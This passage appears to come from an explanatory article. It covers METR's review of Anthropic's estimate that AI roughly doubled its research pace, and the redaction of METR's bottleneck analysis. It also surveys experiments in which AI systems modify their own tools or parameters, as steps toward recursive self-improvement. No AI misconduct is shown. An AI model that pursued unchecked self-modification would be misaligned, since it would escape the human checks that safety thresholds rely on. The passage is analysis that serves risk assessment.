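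Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. Its August 2026 risk report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a less definite private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had a reason to choose the less impressive wording, because faster research could bring it closer to a safety threshold.

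In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, saying that in her reading Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

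The result surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt, who had estimated Claude's share of Anthropic's code in 2025, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasters who relied on METR's 2025 trial to predict the effect of later models would also have underestimated the speedup.

METR's estimate is the strongest published evidence that AI is making AI development faster, but it leaves *k* unknown. Comparing one recent year with the period before it cannot distinguish a very good tool that doubles the pace once from a self-sustaining loop in which better models keep raising it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could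 appear. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, the part that would help most in judging that extrapolation.

### Systems that change themselves

Some researchers have built small loops in which an AI system modifies itself and the new version continues the work. 虎嗅网's survey, which covers developments up to 21 November 2026, sets two conditions for calling this recursive self-improvement. The system must keep the change for later tasks, and the improved system must take part in the next round. Giving a model more time to think about one question fails the first condition, because the model is the same afterwards.

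Most of these systems change the software around a language model, such as its tools, stored memories and instructions. One, AIDE², ran by itself for eight days and found seven improvements. Another, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Neither changed the underlying model, whose abilities limit how far such improvements can go.

In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) edited its own parameters and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It improved for eight rounds in a row, which is closer to a test of *k* than AlphaEvolve's single gain. But eight successive gains are possible even if *k* is below 1. With a first gain of 1% and *k* at 0.9, the eighth gain would be about 0.5%. Smaller models did not benefit or were damaged, and 虎嗅网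 concludes that nobody has yet closed the full loop.

Verification may be the bottleneck in these loops. In one analysis described in the survey, it accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. At those rates, eliminating the cost of proposing changes would lower the total by only about 6% to 25%. Companies whose programmers wait for code review face a similar problem. A self-improving system would have to get better at checking changes as well as proposing them.
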